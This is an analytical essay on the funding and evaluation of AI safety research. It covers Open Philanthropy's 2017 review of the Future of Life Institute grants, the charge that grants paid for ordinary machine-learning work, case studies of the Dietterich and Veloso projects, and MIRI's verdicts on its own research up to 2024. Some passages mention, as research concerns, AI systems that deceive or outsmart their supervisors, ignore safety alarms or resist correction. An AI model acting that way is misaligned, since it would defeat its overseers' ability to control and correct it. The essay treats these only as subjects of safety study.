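Open Philanthropy had come to prefer a different method for its own grants to academics. In a talk that year, Dewey (2017) called the approach "really personal" and hands-on. Staff spent a lot of time with professors and students before deciding what to fund, because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain. Long conversations make it harder for a researcher to win money by adding a few words about safety to an existing plan. They also take much more staff time, and staff time was the part of the FLI grant that Lempel had doubts about.

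Dewey also explained that Open Philanthropy cared so much about the field's growth because a funder can measure it and look for the methods that helped, but cannot test which grants would have made advanced AI safer. He wanted to start tracking this properly. The April assessment did not measure the field's growth or report how many researchers had entered the field because of the competition, how many had stayed, or how many students the projects had trained.

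### Who was judging

Dewey had helped create the programme he was assessing. The Future of Humanity Institute names him, Russell and Tegmark as the first drafters of FLI's open letter and its list of research priorities, and FLI published an expanded account of those priorities with its call for proposals. According to Karnofsky, Dewey had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Projects at both organisations won grants.

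The other people behind the assessment were also closely involved. Lempel judged whether his own work had been worthwhile, and he and Dewey judged the contribution of Amodei, their adviser. Steinhardt and Christiano both advised Open Philanthropy and led projects that won FLI grants. FLI staff read the assessment before Open Philanthropy published it.

Open Philanthropy knew from experience that FLI's interests could affect the information FLI gave it. During the first round, FLI had asked for an early estimate of how much Open Philanthropy might give, and had provided its own estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of the reviewers. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, they found far fewer very strong ones than FLI's estimate had led them to expect. Open Philanthropy attributed such problems to FLI being both its partner and an organization asking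 it for money, which was still the case in 2017.

Despite these ties, the assessment doesn't seem purely promotional. Open Philanthropy said that people in its own movement would probably have done much of their work anyway, admitted that two of the eight marginal projects had disappointed it, and claimed little credit for the growth of the field. These statements are easier to trust because they went against its interests. Dewey also knew the projects and their history better than an outsider could have after a few weeks of study.

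The favourable judgments need more caution, especially those about the value of Amodei's and Lempel's help, because they came from people with a stake in the answer and readers have little evidence to check them against. Karnofsky had acknowledged a year earlier that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber", where its closest advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforced its views. He had also said that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the FLI competition if nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners without an expert panel, but it did not report using an outside panel to judge the results.

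Two or three researchers with no connection to FLI could have rated the first-year reports of the eight marginal projects and eight others, without knowing which were which. Open Philanthropy could then have published the average rating for each group. This would have shown whether its extra money had funded weaker work, without naming any team.

### No later evaluation

When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it said it intended to write publicly about the projects' progress. It did so in the April 2017 assessment, but neither Open Philanthropy nor FLI appears to have published a fuller or later evaluation of the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy continued to support FLI with a grant in June 2018 and then another $100,000 for general support. It names Dewey as the investigator for the later grant.

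Open Philanthropy's published opinion of all eight projects is still based on what the teams had reported after their first year. The longest projects were due to run until about the end of August 2018, 16 months after the assessment came out. By then each team would have sent FLI further progress reports, and the two disappointing projects might have recovered or the six others stalled.

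## The charge that the money paid for ordinary machine-learning research

Open Philanthropy came out of its 2017 assessment more worried that researchers were using safety grants to carry on with their usual work. Other people have made complaints about safety funding that sound much the same, but there are really three different accusations:

- The researchers would have done the work without the money.
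- The money led to new work, but the work has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI.
- The work is new and relevant, but it avoids the hardest part of the problem.

A grant can fail one of these tests and pass another. A mathematician who would have studied superhuman AI without funding doesn't need a grant, however relevant the theorems are. A robotics professor who drops an old project to study warehouse accidents has changed direction, but the new work may matter little once AI is far more capable.

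### Would the research have happened anyway?

Open Philanthropy contrasted proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" with real attempts to find or solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted its money to "complement, not supplement, conventional funding". To screen out proposals that didn't, it made finalists list all their current and pending grants and explain how the project fitted into their present research. Those documents would be the best evidence on this charge, because the researchers wrote them before they had the money, but FLI seems to have published only summaries and abstracts of the winning proposals.

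FLI also scored applicants on their qualifications for the topic and on whether they could finish in the time available, and these criteria had the opposite effect. A professor who proposed the next step in an existing line of work would do better on both than one who proposed to start afresh. The criteria therefore made some relabelling predictable.

In *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, a reviewer who writes under the name Larks considered whether each of a large number of papers "would likely have been created anyway by non-safety-concerned AI researchers". This differs slightly from Open Philanthropy's question, which was whether the same team would have done the work. A grant might persuade a professor to take up a new problem that a company laboratory would have solved a year later. The professor would not be relabelling existing work, but the grant would have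 brought the solution forward by only a year.

Larks read more than 26 papers that FLI had supported and thought much of the 2015 grant money had gone to shorter-term research than safety donors might have chosen. In Larks's view, the valuable long-term projects were mostly at places such as MIRI and FHI, which donors could support without FLI's help. Larks named one exception, a paper by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues on getting useful work out of unreliable agents, and could not see how donors would have paid for it except through FLI.

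FLI does better on Larks's own list of the five most valuable papers of the year. Four of them are also on FLI's list of results: logical induction, a theorem about cooperation between programs that can reason about each other, a model of agents that must predict one another, and the work on interrupting AI systems safely. The fifth was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, had some FLI money. However, researchers at MIRI or FHI helped write all four papers on FLI's list, which fits Larks's view that the best work came from groups donors could have found for themselves. None of the top five came from the ordinary university teams.

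Larks was not a neutral judge of that comparison, having once interned at MIRI and applied for a job at FHI. Larks ends the review by deciding to donate to both.

No one can know for certain what the teams would have done without the 2015 grants, but a patient investigator could get fairly close by comparing each team's papers before and after the award, listing its other grants, and checking what it did when the money ran out.

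### Was it relevant to advanced AI?

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to rank safety research by relevance. Andrew Critch had worked at MIRI and helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, both of which received FLI grants. He also helped organise the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, which FLI supported. He scored ten areas by how much new contributions would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad, and called the scores "entirely subjective".

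Critch scored whole areas as they stood in 2020, not FLI's projects, but several of the projects fall roughly within his areas, as the table shows. A higher neglect score means he thought fewer people were working on the area than its value justified.

| Research area | FLI project in or near it | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Dietterich, unfamiliar objects | 1 | 5 | 3 |
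| Learning people's preferences | Russell and Evans | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | MIRI | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Human–robot interaction | Veloso, robots that describe their routes | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability, or making AI's reasoning understandable | Veloso, explanations | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Critch gave robustness such a low score largely because companies will pay for this research whether or not a charity does. They can't sell products that break down whenever conditions change. He expected further progress mainly to help companies release AI sooner.

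His equally low score for learning people's preferences is more surprising, since in 2015 Open Philanthropy had singled out Russell's and Evans's projects as especially useful. Critch thought companies would mostly use such methods to model their customers. He was also less afraid of a single AI system with the wrong goals than of a world full of systems that each serve their owners and together become too complicated for anybody to govern. He therefore preferred research that would help society supervise AI. Somebody who mainly feared the single system would order the table very differently, so whether someone judges a grant irrelevant depends heavily on which risks they fear.

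In the comments, Christiano disputed the low score for robustness. To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a company will release a system once it makes no more than one serious mistake in 1,000 tasks. In Critch's view, better robustness research lets the company release the system six months earlier, and the public still gets one mistake in 1,000. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If research makes reliability easier to achieve, they will provide more of it, and the public might get one mistake in 2,000.

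Critch replied that reliability matters so much in decisions about real products that he could treat it as roughly the only factor. This is partly an empirical question, and neither he nor Christiano offered data. Critch is right if better methods lead to products coming out sooner with the same error rates, while Christiano is right if they lower the error rates at release.

Christiano also thought many people expect much of the harm from advanced AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it during training. If they are right, research on making good behaviour carry over to new conditions would be close to the centre of the problem.

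A particular grant's relevance to safety is easier to check than a whole research area's. An investigator can see whether later safety researchers or AI companies used the method, and whether it still works on the kinds of systems they now build. Funding a paper that nobody used might still have been a reasonable bet in 2015, but the paper did not turn out to be relevant.

### Did it avoid the hardest part?

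MIRI, which later changed its own strategy, has made the most sweeping of the three complaints. It thinks the field works mostly on matters "orthogonal to the core difficulties", or unrelated to them. This criticism is of the whole field, not FLI's grants in particular. A method can make present-day systems more reliable, and even help with the first very capable ones, yet be useless against a system that plans and deceives better than its supervisors.

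Open Philanthropy now accepts much of this charge. It wrote in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, that many techniques that might make early transformative AI safe seem likely to fail later. Most of them depend on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. The remaining disagreement is whether work on the earlier, easier stage is worth paying for. Open Philanthropy thinks it is, partly because people will have to get through that stage first.

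Because FLI accepted work on present-day problems, most of its 37 projects are open to this complaint, but a few were aimed at the hard part of AI safety, whatever their results. MIRI's project was about agents that do not resist correction, and what happens to a goal when an AI system comes to understand the world in different terms from those its designers used to state the goal. Christiano's was about systems that act as a human supervisor would have wanted, even in matters too complicated for the supervisor to judge alone.

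This complaint is the hardest to settle. Researchers can test a safety method on increasingly capable systems to see where it stops working. An early failure would strongly support MIRI's view, but a long run of successes would be weaker evidence against it, because MIRI expects the trouble to start when a system can outsmart the people testing it.

### The opposite complaint

Some critics outside the safety community think the money changed AI research too much. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing AI systems, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that wealthy donors connected with effective altruism had focused the field on imagined future systems, at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. She was writing about this kind of funding in general.

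Her complaint about distortion and the complaint about relabelling can't both be true of the same project, because a grant doesn't distort research that a laboratory would have done anyway. The 2015 grants seem unlikely to have distorted research on a large scale, since budgets that small might change what one student works on but would hardly redirect a department. Her complaint applies more strongly to the much larger sums that came later.

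### Thomas Dietterich and the unfamiliar object

Dietterich and Veloso each received $200,000 from FLI. They are good cases for testing the complaints because both were established professors with existing research programmes.

Dietterich was working on what he calls the open category problem. An image classifier that has learned a thousand kinds of object will assign any object it is given to one of them. A self-driving car may therefore mistake something new for something familiar. He proposed giving each object an anomaly score and sounding an alarm when the score was too high, so that the car could slow down and pull over.

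Dietterich did not invent this approach for FLI, as his group had been publishing on how to test anomaly detectors since 2013. The same tools also have many ordinary uses. His *Anomaly Detection* lists data cleaning and cybersecurity alongside robust AI, and one of his applications was finding broken sensors in weather networks.

The first-year report gives the charge some support. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the team's biggest change of plan that year was to rebuild its collection of test problems and repeat its analysis, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier draft of a journal article. The work was sensible, but it mostly repaired an existing project.

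Other work that year followed the proposal closely. The team tested conformal prediction, a standard method in which a classifier gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, on kinds of objects that were absent from the training data. With one common type of classifier, more training data made the results worse, because the classifier assigned the new objects to familiar kinds with very high confidence. A neural network trained on small photographs showed a similar effect when the team gave it pictures from the computer game NetHack. The team called the results "terrible" and took them as a reason to develop new methods.

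The main product was a method for setting the alarm's threshold, which Dietterich's team presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. The threshold is hard to choose because there are no labelled examples of unforeseen objects. To set it, the team used a large unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of how much of it was unfamiliar.

For example, suppose the sample has 10,000 objects, about 1,000 of them unfamiliar and 9,000 familiar. In the labelled training data, 98% of familiar objects score below the alarm's threshold, so about 8,820 of the 9,000 should too. If 8,830 objects in the whole sample score below it, about ten of them must be unfamiliar. The alarm would therefore catch about 99% of the unfamiliar objects, and nobody has to label any of them to work this out. It would also go off for about 180 familiar objects.

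Kumar describes this as the first method with a theoretical guarantee for detecting such objects. It answers the question Dietterich had posed to FLI, and it is much more than an old project renamed.

It is less clear whether he needed FLI's money for the project. FLI wanted to avoid work that the National Science Foundation might fund, and his project would have fitted the Foundation's 2015 announcement on self-monitoring systems well. But FLI chose him before the announcement, which stated an intent to fund such work but did not guarantee him a grant.

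Dietterich certainly cared about the subject. He made it the theme of his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in February 2016, later published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the abstract for a 2017 talk, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Anomaly Detection*, he complained that virtually all AI research had concentrated on raw performance. In *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021), he was still presenting work on both halves of the FLI proposal, classifying objects and choosing actions, about three years after the last FLI projects were due to end.

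This persistence makes it hard to believe that he took up safety for the money. But it also makes it more likely that he would have done the work without FLI, which weakens the case that the grant made a difference.

The guarantee has limits that matter for more advanced AI. It holds only if the sample represents what the system will meet later. A car might catch 99% of the kinds of strange object that were on the roads when the team collected its data, but have no protection against a kind that appears the following year. The method also assumes that the system will do the safe thing when the alarm sounds. That is reasonable for a car, but MIRI worries about systems that have their own reasons to ignore the alarm.

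Dietterich later became interested in a broader kind of robustness, that of the human organisations that use AI. Critch gave the area one point out of ten, but in the same discussion he praised Dietterich for this broader interest, while noting that his paper on the subject had only eight citations.

The 2021 talk lists Dan Hendrycks among Dietterich's student collaborators. Hendrycks went on to lead the Center for AI Safety, a prominent research and advocacy group. A funder trying to build a field would welcome that connection, but it doesn't show that the grant drew Hendrycks into the subject.

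### Manuela Veloso and the talking robots

Veloso's CoBot robots carried things around a university building and guided visitors. By the time of her first report to FLI, they had been navigating on their own for several years and had covered more than 1,000 kilometres. A project that used them could easily have just continued this existing robotics work.

Veloso's research question seems to have changed. In *The intersection of artificial intelligence and robotics*, an interview recorded in 2015, she described her work as giving robots an independent cycle of perception, cognition and action. *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the robots had become good enough at navigation for the team to take a "new direction", towards robots that talk to people about what they have done. The robots spent long periods out of sight, and the team wanted to know what had happened on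 the way.

Two papers followed in 2016. In one, the team divided a robot's recorded route into segments and turned each into a sentence. The amount of detail could vary, because a programmer might want the whole journey with battery levels, while a visitor might want only the travel time between two offices. In the other, the team studied how people ask for more or less detail and trained a language model to recognise those requests, so that the robot could adjust its account.

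On this evidence, Veloso passes the first test better than Dietterich does. The equipment was old, but the work on explanations appears to have been new to her group. Someone else might well have done it, though, since DARPA's programme on explainable AI suggests that the topic was about to attract money anyway and that FLI was a year or two early.

The proposal was also much more ambitious than these two papers. Veloso had planned to explain recommendations and inferences as well as actions, to deal with uncertainty, and to cover flying robots and teams of robots. The papers mainly describe where a robot went, and her team was still working on why it chose one route over another.

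A CoBot navigates with a map, a planned route and measured distances to the walls, so its records already contain a truthful account of its journey that only needs translating into English. A large neural network keeps no such readable plan. It can produce a fluent explanation of its own behaviour, but there is no log to check the explanation against. The later problem of interpretability is mostly to find out what the network is doing, and a method for putting known facts into sentences helps little with that.

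Critch still rated Veloso's subjects among the most useful, with six points for human–robot interaction and eight for interpretability. But an area's rating is a poor guide to the individual projects in it. Veloso was working in a highly rated area, but her method doesn't carry over to the systems that now matter most. Dietterich was working in a poorly rated area and produced a result that could, in principle, apply to any classifier that gives a usable anomaly score.

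Two projects out of 37 can't show how common relabelling was, but they suggest that the usual case may have been a mixture, in which an established team applied its existing tools to a new question, did some of what it promised, and spent some of the time finishing older work.

### What defenders of the grants say

Open Philanthropy's main defence is that the grants helped build the field, which could make a project worthwhile even if it added nothing new. This defence has some merit, because senior figures such as Dietterich and Veloso gave the subject a standing that MIRI could not. Dietterich helped run the workshop on reliable machine learning with researchers from MIRI and Stanford, and Veloso spoke at a workshop on safety and control for AI at her own university in June 2016.

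But the defence holds only if the money changed somebody's behaviour. A professor who takes a grant, adds a paragraph about safety and continues the same research makes the field look larger than it is. If this happens often, graduate students will notice, and they may conclude that researchers mention safety only to get grants.

Part of the dispute is about what "AI safety" means. Critch pointed out that the term ordinarily includes the safety of self-driving cars as well as of superintelligence, and wanted a separate term for preventing human extinction. FLI had asked for research to make AI "robust and/or beneficial", and expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education. A computer scientist who proposed work on unreliable classifiers was offering what FLI had asked for, so the complaint in such a case is really against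 FLI for making its request so broad.

Another defence is that nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "premature to have confident expectations" about which directions would matter. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher and FLI co-founder, argued in 2017 that the field needed a portfolio of research covering different assumptions.

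FLI funded researchers who disagreed about how an AI system could safely change itself. Ramana Kumar received a grant to build programs that prove their own changes are safe. FLI also funded IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory whose proposal described such proofs as "not proving much at all" because they needed unrealistic assumptions. IDSIA wanted to let a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep the ones that experience supported. At most one of these approaches was likely to suit the AI that people eventually built, and funding both meant that FLI did not have to guess which.

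The value of spreading the money depends on diminishing returns. As an invented example, suppose three kinds of advanced AI are equally likely, and a funder can pay for nine projects, each useful for only one kind. If all nine projects address the same kind, there is a one-in-three chance that all are useful, and otherwise none are. Funding three projects on each kind guarantees three useful ones, the same number on average. Spreading is better only if the first useful project on a topic is worth more than the ninth. If the first is worth 10 points and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, spreading the money yields 17.5 points, while concentrating it yields about 6.7 on average.

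The portfolio argument is a good answer to the complaint about relevance, because it implies that most projects in a sound portfolio will turn out to be irrelevant. It doesn't answer the complaint about relabelling, since research that would have happened anyway adds no variety. A portfolio should also give more weight to more likely possibilities, and FLI's included little work on deep learning.

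FLI also funded Owen Cotton-Barratt's plan to model how safety funders should divide their money between near-term and long-term problems. His summary gives reasons for both. Researchers are better at answering near-term questions, and work on those has to happen soon if it is to happen at all. Long-term work can wait until more people have joined the field, but the field may need to start building its abilities early.

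Defenders can also point out that some topics FLI funded later became central. Seven of the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call are about making AI models more transparent, and five are about finding inputs or conditions that break a model's safety training, or about training that holds up better. Ten years earlier, FLI was paying for work on explanations, attacks against learning systems and the fragility of deep networks. Critch's neglect scores suggest FLI was early, at least on interpretability, which he thought was badly neglected in 2015 and less so in 2020.

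A topic's later success is only weak evidence that an early grant helped. The 2025 research is about large language models, and most of the 2015 methods were designed for quite different systems. Crediting FLI would require finding later researchers who built on the 2015 results, or people who learned the subject on a 2015 project and stayed in the field.

### How later calls changed

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call looks in several ways like a response to these complaints. FLI had offered about $6 million for almost anything that would make AI more robust or beneficial. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months and listed 21 research areas, each with its own eligibility criteria and suggested projects. It marked eight as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others.

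It also described two dangers. AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and safety methods might break down as AI far surpassed human abilities. Applicants might have to explain how their project would help with one of these. FLI had also asked applicants to say why their work was topical, but "robust and beneficial" is a much easier standard to meet than addressing a specific danger.

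These changes make relabelling harder. A professor who studies mistakes in image recognition could have applied to FLI with hardly any change of plan, but in 2025 would have had to start working on language models. Relabelling is still possible, because applicants can take their wording from a detailed list. Some areas on the list, such as attacks on machine learning systems, already had many researchers who were not especially worried about advanced AI.

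A narrow list of research areas also has a drawback. Open Philanthropy admitted that its choice leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew, and said it was not a list of the objectively most important ones. In 2015 it had thought it was too early for the confidence needed to narrow the list. If its evaluators have misjudged the danger, a narrow call will repeat their mistake across many grants, which a broad call would be less likely to do.

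The complaint about the hardest part of the problem also applies to the new call. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three areas, and two of them, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, are close to what MIRI thinks the field neglects. Open Philanthropy still said there was an important possibility that no current approach would be enough for superintelligence, and two of its other areas were about theories of how models will behave in new conditions. But it was clearly more eager to fund experiments on existing language models.

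Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply, saying it had seen many researchers switch into safety over the last few years and do work with real impact. If so, its worry from 2017 does not hold for academics in general, and the right offer can change what they do. But it gave no names or numbers, and those researchers switched at a time when language models had made the subject far more prominent and companies were hiring for it. Comparing what they published before and after they switched would show how many had changed their work rather than only its description.

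## MIRI's judgements of its own research, 2017–2025

The charge of relabelling never applied to MIRI, because few other people were doing similar mathematics. Its critics doubted both the quality of the work and whether it would ever matter. Between 2018 and 2025, MIRI and its staff gave several verdicts on these questions, some as bleak as anything Open Philanthropy had written. Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, had gone from funding about a quarter of MIRI's budget to funding more than half.

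### One enthusiastic review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but in October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for acting "sooner than expected".

The more important reason was a very positive review of logical induction, the result that MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy in 2016 to keep secret. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of its close advisers, and the machine learning community in general, considered this person outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

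Logical induction treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose a program keeps pricing the bet "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, for one distant digit after another. Someone who sold those bets would pay out about one time in ten and make an average profit of 10 cents per bet. A program counts as a logical inductor only if no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited amount, so a logical inductor must eventually lower this price to about 10 cents. The guarantee doesn't cover how long this takes, and the reviewers had criticized MIRI's earlier paper on inductive coherence for the same limitation.

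After the review, Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments "still leaves us skeptical" about the value of MIRI's research, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. This was a claim that a sceptic could accept. Three months earlier, Dewey had given a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 10% chance of helping significantly.

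The weight of one glowing review depends on how many people had looked at the work, and the grant page doesn't include that number. If, hypothetically, ten excellent researchers had read MIRI's papers and each had a 10% chance of loving them whatever their merits, there would be a 65% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. In Open Philanthropy's favour, it had said in advance what might change its mind. It wrote in 2016 that it would remain very uncertain about logical induction until MIRI had written it up, and that it would probably increase its support if a strong argument for the research emerged. The review was the kind of evidence it had been waiting for, although Open Philanthropy seems to have learned more from it about the technical quality of the work than about its relevance to safety.

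The second reason concerned how a large grant would be seen, not the research itself. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in AI safety, and it feared that a large one to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several more, so it worried less about this.

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy based the grant amount on MIRI's own conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy offered half of that estimate, $1.25 million a year, on condition that MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy generally avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, because relying too heavily on one funder makes an organisation fragile.

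### Larger grants for the same reasons

Two more grants for general support followed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, the largest grant MIRI had received.

| Date of grant | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
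|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgment, partly about the signal it would send |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Half of MIRI's conservative spending estimate |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |

The four grants total about $14.6 million, and the one that followed the 2016 review makes up less than 4% of that. On the pages for 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy says that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before and that a committee had decided the amount. It gives no new argument for MIRI.

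Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several organisations, discussed it, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among the organisations. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. It chose averaging over a majority vote so that one member's strong opinion could still count, in keeping with hits-based giving. It had set up the committee because it struggled to decide how much each organisation should get and to understand their strengths and weaknesses well enough to hold them to account.

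Open Philanthropy also admitted that it was providing less oversight and vetting than it wanted to, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. This weakens the safeguard in the 2017 grant, which required MIRI to raise half its money elsewhere. That requirement is a useful check if the other donors form their own opinions of MIRI, but much less useful if they give because they think Open Philanthropy has already vetted it.

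The 2020 grant also took Open Philanthropy past its usual limit. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 one would provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million of the new grant was to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had partnered with Open Philanthropy. Without his contribution, the proportion is almost exactly half, so Open Philanthropy may have applied its limit only to its main funders' money. It later dropped the partnership and other funders made up the difference, which is why Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750.

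### A programme that outsiders could not see

In 2017, MIRI began a new set of projects based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Soares described them in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), which he wrote with other staff. By the time of the last two grants, MIRI was putting much of its effort into this work, which the 2016 reviewers had never read.

Modern AI depends on gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. Developers can build very capable systems this way without understanding how they work. MIRI feared that such a system would end up with goals different from the ones its developers had trained it for, much as people invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for passing on their genes.

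MIRI therefore looked for another foundation for AI systems that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It did not expect this approach to be as fast or as easy to use as ordinary machine learning. It also wanted to identify parts of reasoning that people could inspect directly, and to run experiments on safety problems that nobody had yet put into a computer environment. Much of this involved writing software, so MIRI could hire good engineers as well as the unusual mathematicians it had needed before.

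The research still aimed at deconfusion. Soares gave the example of infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now discuss without talking nonsense. He wanted people to be able to think that clearly about what an AI system is aiming at. He accepted that outsiders would have to judge such progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations.

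MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because it could not tell whether its discoveries would make AI more capable. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer returns an upper and a lower limit for each answer, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so sharing an idea like that does no harm. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the development of the systems it was worried about. Researchers had also reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

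These are serious reasons, but Soares also acknowledged several drawbacks of the policy. One was that prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support, and he expected MIRI to feel the full effect of this. He said MIRI could now accept that because money had become less of a constraint. Open Philanthropy had increased its support with a 2017 grant, largely because a piece of MIRI's work impressed an expert reader, and the extra money must have made it easier for MIRI to stop showing its work to such readers.

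Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2016 that MIRI would bring more people into AI safety. In the *2018 Update*, however, Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to build the field or influence other researchers, because plenty of people were already doing that. By MIRI's own account, only its research could justify grants from 2018 onward.

Soares was optimistic about the new research. He reported that none of his colleagues doing the work expected it "to die soon", and that some hoped it might eventually lead to solutions for all the basic problems of making AI safe.

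### "Largely failed"

A year later MIRI reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. Two months after that, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) announced that its senior staff had become much more pessimistic, and quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed".

He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to keep it as their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought very advanced AI might arrive. Some staff still believed in the underlying theory and kept trying to rescue the work. Others left or turned to different experiments.

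Soares, who knew the project best, did not know why it had failed. He named three possibilities: MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was simply very hard, or the theory was wrong. If MIRI had carried out the idea badly, another team might have succeeded with the same money. If the problem was too hard, Open Philanthropy had made a reasonable bet and lost. If the theory was wrong, a sharp reviewer might have noticed in 2018. But MIRI had kept most of the work private, so outsiders had very little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

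A later project offers a little evidence of bad management. In 2021 MIRI offered more than $1 million in bounties for a data set that would train AI models to reveal more of their reasoning. It also hoped to attract somebody who could build an organisation around the task without much supervision. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project had ended without achieving either aim. It added that a shortage of people able to run things was holding back many of MIRI's ambitions. That shortage may have hurt the earlier programme too, though MIRI did not make the connection.

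MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure in 2020 before asking donors for more money. It cancelled its usual fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case when it had firmer plans. Being candid carried less financial risk because MIRI had already received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year and about $2 million from others. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its earlier forecast of $6.8 million, mainly because the pandemic had forced it to relocate staff.

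MIRI was cutting back its 2017 projects and continuing agent foundations, the older programme that Open Philanthropy had reviewed in 2016. A member of MIRI's staff explained this in an online discussion soon after the announcement, to correct some readers who had taken it as a judgment on agent foundations. The same December statement praised two new pieces of theory. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary with its surroundings, and treat that boundary as one of several ways to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the true explanation may not be among those the reasoner has considered. Kosoy had also published a paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics* that seems to have grown out of the unpublished draft the 2016 reviewers disagreed about.

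The failure is still some evidence about the older work, because Soares had presented the two programmes as different approaches to the same confusion. He had warned readers that if logical induction did not excite them, the new research probably wouldn't either. Someone who doubted in 2016 that MIRI's approach would lead to anything buildable could reasonably have doubted it a bit more in 2020. But no theorem from the earlier programme had turned out to be false, and nobody had tried to build a safe AI system with one.

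### The turn to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. MIRI (2024) said it had scaled back its research ambitions in 2021 and 2022, which was one reason it did not need to raise money.

In early 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably come before research from then on. MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop the development of AI more intelligent than people. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time and had gained some hope that governments might intervene. Politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but he knew of no plan with better odds.

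His update contains MIRI's broadest judgement of technical research. He wrote that not much progress had been made, "including at MIRI", compared with how much the world needed. That is a severe standard, by which several excellent theorems could still amount to little progress, so the sentence does not mean that MIRI had come to think its papers were poor.

In a footnote to the update, one person who disagreed with the change argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. This person wanted more experimental work and more effort to persuade AI companies and government scientists with technical arguments.

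That June, MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group that raised its own money, but decided against both. It also said the team had done "stellar work". Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

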